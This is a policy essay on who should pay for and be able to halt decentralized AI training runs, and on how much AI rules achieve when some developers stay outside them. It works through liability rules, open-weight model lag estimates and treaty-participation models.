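Suppose a criminal uses a pooled model to cause $10 million of damage, and a court decides that the people who trained it must pay. The run had 200 contributors and a coordinator who has $1 million. Investigators can identify 12 of the contributors.

If each contributor pays according to its share of the computing, and the shares are equal, each owes $50,000. The 12 who can be found pay $600,000 in total. The coordinator supplied no computing, so it owes nothing, even though it designed the run and chose to publish the model. The court could correct this by assigning the coordinator 30 per cent of the blame. The coordinator would then owe $3 million but could pay only the $1 million it has, while the 12 contributors would owe $35,000 each. Victims would still recover only $1.42 million.

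If a run uses Gauntlet, Covenant's program for rating updates, a court could use the recorded ratings to assign contributors unequal shares of liability. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes simulations that checked whether contributors who train on more data get higher ratings. But the ratings measure how useful an update is, so a saboteur who sent a single harmful update might owe less than anyone else.

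Under joint liability, the coordinator and each of the 12 contributors owe the full $10 million. If the authorities can seize $300,000 from each contributor, victims recover $4.6 million. If all 12 are rich, they can cover the $9 million that the coordinator cannot by paying $750,000 each, which is fifteen times an equal share among all 200 contributors. But victims would more likely pursue whoever has the most money. A university that lent one server might have to pay the whole $9 million and then try to recover some of it from the other contributors, 188 of whom cannot be found.

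The last option is to make the coordinator alone liable and require it to buy insurance. Under the table's assumptions, the policy pays first and the coordinator pays the rest itself.

| Rule | Calculation | Victims recover |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, contributors only | 12 × $50,000 | $0.6 million |
| Shares, with 30 per cent for the coordinator | $1 million + 12 × $35,000 | $1.42 million |
| Joint liability, $300,000 from each contributor | $1 million + 12 × $300,000 | $4.6 million |
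| Joint liability, at least one rich contributor | $1 million + $9 million | $10 million |
| Coordinator only, no insurance | $1 million | $1 million |
| Coordinator only, $5 million policy | $5 million + $1 million | $6 million |
| Coordinator only, $10 million policy | $10 million | $10 million |

Insurance works best here, since it can pay a claim without ruining a contributor who happened to be easy to find. Its price depends on how often training runs lead to claims, which nobody knows. If one run in a thousand led to a $10 million claim, the average cost would be $10,000 per run. An insurer that charged double to cover expenses and uncertainty would ask for $20,000, about 3 per cent of what Covenant's computing would have cost at the prices used earlier. At one run in a hundred, the premium would be $200,000, or about 30 per cent. Insurers have no history of such claims from which to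 estimate the rate, and some may refuse to offer cover. A $10 million policy would also pay for very little of the harm from a pandemic.

If the coordinator has no insurance, even its $1 million may not be available to pay damages. Bittensor's token fell 15 per cent when Covenant AI announced its departure, so a coordinator that kept that sum in the token would have had $850,000 left. Alliance News' *Astrid Intelligence positive despite Bittensor volatility* (2026) mentions an unnamed "prominent subnet operator" that left the network and sold much of its holdings. A defendant can also move cryptocurrency abroad within minutes, probably before a judge can freeze it.

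### Proof of causation

The example assumes the victims have already won. To win, they would have to show that the criminal used this particular model, that it made a difference, and that somebody's carelessness in training or releasing it was to blame. All of this is difficult with open weights. Nobody has a record of what the criminal asked, he may have altered his copy, and the defendants will argue that another free model would have worked just as well.

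Proving that an individual contributor made a difference to the model is close to impossible. During the Covenant run, an average of 24.4 contributors were sending in updates at any time, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them. If one had stayed away, another would usually have taken its place and the model would have turned out much the same, so every contributor could truthfully say that its own server made no difference.

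Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules when victims could not prove who was responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women who had developed cancer after their mothers took a drug during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to market share. But they had to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market, while 12 contributors out of 200 supplied only 6 per cent of the computing. The manufacturers had also all sold a harmful drug, whereas a contributor may have had no reason to think the finished model would be dangerous.

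Holding partners or the coordinator liable avoids part of this problem. Victims would need to prove only that the project as a whole was careless, for example because the coordinator released the model without testing it. They would still have to link the model to the crime.

### A registered responsible person

A state could require a named person or company to register as responsible for a large pooled training run before it starts. The EU already has a similar rule for clinical trials, which must have a sponsor and a means of compensating injured participants. The registrant would hold insurance, keep a record of contributors and have a tested way of halting the run. The registry could keep the registrant's name confidential unless something went wrong.

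With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the rule would have excluded Covenant-72B, which used about half that. It would not affect Folding@home, which does not train a general-purpose model. A university that organises volunteers already has a scientist in charge and usually some insurance. The rule would be an obstacle for a pseudonymous developer, but 10^24 FLOP of computing costs around $1.4 million, so few hobbyists would need to register.

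A group might put forward a front man who has no money or control over the run. To prevent this, the registry could require proof of insurance before the run starts and make the applicant demonstrate that it can halt a small test run. Groups that ignore the registry are harder to deal with. The law could use the test from *Lido* to make everyone who meaningfully participated in managing an unregistered run jointly liable. It could also make starting such a run an offence. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that the model harmed anyone, just as they did not have to prove money laundering to convict Storm of the licensing charge.

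Victims of an unregistered run could still go uncompensated because nobody is able to pay. Britain compensates victims of uninsured drivers through a fund that motor insurers finance. Only a handful of pooled runs are likely to register, so a similar fund for AI would need other contributors too, perhaps through a small charge on all large training runs.

### Duties on validators, hosts or deployers

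A validator has to load the current model to score each update, so it is well placed to notice dangerous abilities. The law could require it to test for them every few weeks. Victims could then prove that the validator missed a test, which is far easier than proving the effect of one server. But many validators may be no richer than the contributors, and few would risk a $10 million judgment for a modest income in tokens. Volunteer projects would struggle to find validators. It makes more sense to give the testing duty to the responsible person, who has insurance and can pay the validator to run the tests.

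Hosts have money and are easy to find. But if they were liable for every model or update they stored, they would probably refuse small projects rather than check each one, and harmless volunteer science would suffer most. A duty to remove files after a court order or a specific warning would do less damage. EU law already takes this approach by removing a host's legal protection if it learns of illegal content and fails to act. However, a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal content, so legislators would have to say which models count. American hosts would invoke Section 230, which protects websites from liability for most of what others post, but whether that includes model weights is unsettled.

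Making only deployers liable would burden volunteers least, because they would owe nothing if a business later misused the model. It would also make causation easier to prove. A company that sells a medical chatbot has customers, records of the chatbot's answers and usually insurance. It would have an incentive to avoid untested models, because the Apache licence disclaims the developer's liability and leaves the company little chance of recovering its losses from the developer.

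Deployer liability does not help in the $10 million example. The criminal ran his own copy, so he is the only deployer, and he is unlikely to have $10 million. The rule suits ordinary product failures and could exist alongside a responsible person for the training run.

### Stopping a run

None of these payments would stop a training run already under way. To halt training, a court needs someone who can carry out its order, and that may not be the person with the most money. In the Ooki case, the penalty probably mattered less than the rest of the judgment. Orrick banned further violations and ordered the website taken down, because he thought removing it might be the only way to make the ban effective. The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023) reports that the order extended to American companies providing web hosting or domain names, so it did not depend on the DAO's cooperation.

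The Covenant run could have been stopped in several places. The team could have had the validator reject every update, or Cloudflare could have closed the storage accounts. Cutting off the token payments would have worked more slowly. Kryś and colleagues warn that a leaderless run, in which machines exchange updates directly, might have no such weak point.

A decentralized training run can finish before a court rules on it. At the pace Lidin and colleagues report, Covenant-72B needed about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each, or 80 days of continuous training. The CFTC took more than eight months to win its case against Ooki DAO, even though nobody opposed it. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but only if the government learns of the run and has a law that lets it seek the order. The American state laws on frontier models would not help, because their thresholds are far above anything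 a volunteer network has trained.

With a registered responsible person, officials would have someone to contact on the first day and a halt procedure that already works. Contributors could still continue elsewhere from their own copies of the model, but they would need a new coordinator and new storage, and would lose the registered run's insurance.

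## Whether rules still help when some developers stay outside

No law, order or treaty described so far binds every developer able to build a dangerous model. How much partial coverage helps depends on how the risks from different developers combine. For some dangers, though not all, one racing developer can undo everyone else's restraint, as the collective-action argument suggests, which makes partial coverage nearly useless.

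### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which people's separate efforts can protect a community. If x_i is the effort of person i and X is the protection everyone gets, the three rules are:

- Sum: X = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n. Every contribution counts, as when neighbours pay into a fund for street lights.
- Weakest link: X = min(x_i). Only the smallest contribution counts. On an island where each resident builds a stretch of sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch.
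- Best shot: X = max(x_i). Only the largest contribution counts, as when several crews fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

The total risk of accidents inside laboratories is mostly the sum of the risks at each one. Any laboratory that trains and tests powerful systems might lose control of a system, and precautions there remove that laboratory's share of the risk whatever the others do.

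Misuse of a published model comes closer to weakest-link risk. A criminal who wants help with an attack can pick whichever model helps most and refuses least, so strict filters at five companies achieve little if a sixth publishes the weights of an equally capable model. But only publishers of models above some level of capability matter, because a weak model is not dangerous even without safeguards. Some criminals will also fail to find the best model or be unable to afford the hardware to run it.

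Defence sometimes follows the best-shot rule, under which protection depends on the single best effort. Once one company finds and fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the fix is safer, even from attacks that use models no law covers.

In theory, people should free-ride least under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who slacks lowers their own protection too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in experiments. The result is not very reassuring for open weights, since a publisher may lose little when a stranger misuses its model.

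The economist Scott Barrett applied similar distinctions to treaties in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because as long as the virus circulated in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating. Richer countries therefore gained by paying for vaccination in poorer ones, and the last natural case was in 1977. Governments could likewise offer outside developers free testing and security help. That would work with developers that are careless or short of money, but not with those that object to the rules.

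### Six developers and one outsider

A simple model shows how much partial coverage can achieve against accidents. Six developers each have a 4 per cent chance of a serious accident in a given year, and regulation lowers this to 1 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If p_i is the risk at developer i, the chance of at least one accident is:

P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_6)

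| Coverage | Calculation | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1 − 0.96^6 | 21.7% |
| All six developers | 1 − 0.99^6 | 5.9% |
| Five developers, one outside | 1 − 0.99^5 × 0.96 | 8.7% |

Covering five of the six developers lowers the risk by 13.0 percentage points, about 82 per cent of the 15.9-point reduction from covering all six.

The result is worse if the outsider was already the least careful developer. If its risk is 10 per cent, the chance of an accident is 26.6 per cent without regulation and 14.4 per cent with the other five covered. The incomplete law achieves only 59 per cent of the risk reduction that full coverage would.

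Regulation could also make the outsider more dangerous, for example by sending it customers whom it rushes to serve. The benefit disappears if the outsider's risk rises to:

1 − 0.96^6 / 0.99^5 ≈ 17.7 per cent

That is more than four times its original risk. The benefit would also disappear if the law led four new developers, each with a 4 per cent risk, to set up outside it.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the accidents are independent, meaning that an accident at one developer makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. But developers use similar methods and software, so one hidden flaw could affect them all. In the extreme case, a single cause triggers every accident, and the chance of at least one equals the largest individual risk. That chance would be 4 per cent whether regulation covered five developers or none.

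The model also treats every accident as equally bad. An accident with the most capable system would probably do more harm than one with a system several months behind, so a law that binds the leading developers may achieve more than 82 per cent of the benefit.

### Many developers deciding whether to publish

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even among developers with good intentions. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts if they personally judge it beneficial, the action happens more often than it should, because one person who overestimates the benefit is enough. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar effect in auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

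For example, publishing a certain model would do more harm than good. Each developer estimates the net effect with a normally distributed error, whose standard deviation is equal to the true net harm. A single developer then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is beneficial. If six developers decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.84^6 ≈ 65 per cent

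A release ban that binds five of the six brings this back down to 16 per cent. Partial coverage can therefore help even with published weights, if the danger comes from developers honestly misjudging whether to release. It helps much less against a company whose business depends on publishing, such as Moonshot, which will probably publish whatever the others decide.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone when others in the same position disagree. A licensing agency is one way to enforce it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critique published online, notes that Bostrom and his co-authors themselves admit that history does not clearly support the principle. Many people have done good by defying a consensus. This is a strong objection to suppressing ideas, which others can test and correct, but a weaker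 objection to restricting the release of weights, because a publisher cannot undo a mistaken release.

### How long a slowdown lasts

Some dangers depend mainly on the most capable system in the world, whoever owns it. If a law slows the leading developers, a developer outside its reach can keep going and eventually overtake them.

Let L be the outsider's lag, in months of progress at the leaders' former pace, and let s be the fraction of that pace at which the covered developers continue. The outsider moves at the full former pace. After t months it has made t months of progress and the leaders have made st, so it catches up when:

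t = L + st

t = L / (1 − s)

If developers outside the rules are 4 months behind and keep advancing at the leaders' original speed, they catch up in 4 / 0.5 = 8 months when the leaders slow to half speed. If the leaders slow by only a fifth, catching up takes 4 / 0.2 = 20 months.

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but does not delay the frontier any further. After 8 months at half speed, the frontier is where it would have been after 4 months without the law, so the delay is 4 months. After 20 months at four-fifths speed, the delay is also 4 months. In this model, the delay can never exceed the outsider's original lag. A government that wants a delay of several years therefore has to bring the outsider under the law or slow it down too.

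Outsiders may slow down anyway if they depend on the leaders. They read the leaders' papers, hire people who have worked there and sometimes train on the answers of closed models. If a share d of the outsider's progress is borrowed in this way and slows along with the leaders, the outsider catches up after:

t = L / [(1 − d)(1 − s)]

With d = 0.5 and the other values as before, this takes 16 months instead of 8, and the delay doubles to 8 months. Once the outsider catches up, it has nobody ahead to copy. Its own research would move it forward at half speed, no faster than the slowed leaders.

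This is probably too favourable to regulation. At first the outsider can still copy models four months ahead of its own, so slowing the leaders would affect it only as the gap closed. Nobody knows the value of d either.

There is some indirect evidence that borrowing matters. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that Chinese models lag by three to six months, and that better defences against distillation, together with restrictions on renting chips, could increase the lag to as much as nine. Several Chinese laboratories deny depending on distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than the leading American models. This makes sense because closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves developers fewer answers to copy.

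### How far open models trail

The lag of open-weight models is the best available guide to L, since many of the strongest developers that might stay outside an American or European regime publish their weights. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, using an index that combines many benchmarks. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

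The result depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Under Epoch AI's main method, an open model has caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-estimates. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

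Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models, and the index can't include models without public scores.

The lag between open and closed models also changes from week to week. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had been released in the 29 days since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Rules binding only American publishers would therefore not have covered the strongest open model.

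In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier.

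AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was released. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks must therefore be more than seven months, outside AISI's range.

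AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks, and none has active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so a determined attacker might do better with them.

Later tests had similar results. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an Epoch AI index of cyber skills. These results do not show that the gap has widened since July, because the tests are different.

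A criminal with ordinary equipment faces a longer lag, because the best open models need expensive servers. The best open model that fits on a single processor scores 23 index points below the top, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below, according to a Mozilla report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate of the overall lag, 4.4 months, is close to Epoch AI's.

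Putting AISI's upper figure of seven months into the race formula gives 14 months before an outsider catches leaders who move at half speed.

### What defenders can do in a few months

Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown explain why such a lag tends to persist in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford a model of a given capability, but the biggest spenders can also build a better model with the same budget as before. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first at a few large developers and spread later. Heim, Pilz and Brown want governments to use the time before they spread to prepare defences.

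Rules that cover only some developers are useful even where they cannot stop a capability from spreading. If the law requires the leading developers to test their models and report what they find, officials learn of a dangerous capability months before a developer outside the rules has a model with it. Requiring the tests before release would give officials a little more time.

Software companies, such as browser makers, can use that time to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers have a similar tool, if they have access to the strongest closed model. But users are not safe until they install the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test on Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in its source code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser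 for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla could reduce this risk by shipping updates sooner after the fixes become public.

Other organisations are much slower. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about different defenders. A four-month lead helps a company that updates its software automatically far more than it helps a hospital with old machines that nobody may switch off.

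Defenders also need access to the better models, which refused to help Hugging Face during the July 2026 break-in. A regime that relies on the lag should require closed developers to give verified defenders access without the usual refusals.

Attackers who use open models also have a cost advantage. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can make 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which may partly make up for V4-Pro's lower skill.

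The time gained helps much less against biological weapons, because vaccines take years. It is still long enough to warn companies that make synthetic DNA about new sequences to screen for, or to stockpile masks.

### Users and researchers who move

A strict law may push users and researchers towards developers it does not bind. A similar problem in climate policy is called carbon leakage. If one country taxes emissions, some of its steel production may move to a country without the tax. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home, and most estimates from economic models are between 5 and 30 per cent.

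In the accident example, the five covered developers lower their yearly risks by 15 percentage points in total. With 30 per cent leakage, the outsider's risk would rise by 4.5 points to 8.5 per cent. The chance of at least one accident would then be 13.0 per cent, and the law would still achieve 55 per cent of the full benefit. Leakage would have to reach about 91 per cent to cancel the benefit.

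AI users can switch models more easily than a steelworks can relocate. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* covers businesses using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Chinese models' share of the text these businesses processed rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. Low prices explain this better than regulation, which can hardly have caused it because American rules were light and the EU had not yet begun to enforce its own.

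Text volume also exaggerates the closed companies' losses. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Revenue matters more than volume here because it funds the next training run. Someone who downloads free weights gives the publisher no money, although they may help it attract investors and staff.

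Researchers moving could matter more, because they take knowledge with them. They would not have to go abroad, since they could start a company with too little revenue for the full duties of the American state laws to apply. There is little evidence on how many researchers would leave because of safety rules, and some might prefer to work under such rules.

### Bringing outsiders in

Setting conditions on access to a large market is the most direct way to limit displacement. The EU charges importers of steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them, so producers gain less by moving abroad. MacCarthy's plan to make safety reviews a condition of selling a model in the United States would work similarly, but it would not influence a publisher that doesn't want paying customers there.

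A country may also prefer to stay out of a treaty and leave the burden to others, a problem that Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) analyses. In a simple example, six countries consider a treaty. A country gives up 10 by joining, and each member's restraint is worth 3 to every country, including those that stay out. If all six join, each gains 6 × 3 − 10 = 8, but a country that joins alone loses 7.

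In this example, only four countries would remain members. Each gains 4 × 3 − 10 = 2. If one left, restraint would leave the other three worse off, so the treaty would collapse and the country that left would gain nothing. A fifth country gains 12 by staying out and only 5 by joining, so it stays out. Partial membership is thus the normal outcome when countries cannot punish outsiders.

Two provisions can improve on it. Under a minimum-participation clause, the treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined. If the clause requires all six, no country can enjoy the benefits from outside, so each does better by joining. Members can also impose trade restrictions on outsiders. In the example, if a restriction lowers an outsider's payoff by more than 7, the outsider does better by joining once four or more others are members.

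The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals had ratified it. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined.

For AI, a clause could set the threshold as a share of computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A treaty that required 80 per cent could start without China if the United States joined along with countries that have a little under half of the remaining 18 per cent. A threshold above 90 per cent would require both the United States and China. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues takes the simpler approach of starting with those two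 countries.

A demanding clause gives a veto to each country whose ratification it requires. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries and has still not taken effect. A similar wait for AI rules would delay real benefits, because a law that covers only the leaders already reduces accidents and gives defenders time. It makes more sense to use the clause only for the most burdensome duties, such as a slowdown, and to start testing and reporting at once.

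Outsiders can also join later. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. The equivalent for AI might be access to advanced chips for countries that accept inspections. Joining late would work best against laboratory accidents, because a new member's risk falls as soon as it adopts the precautions. It would do less to prevent misuse, because weights that the country's companies had already published would remain in circulation.
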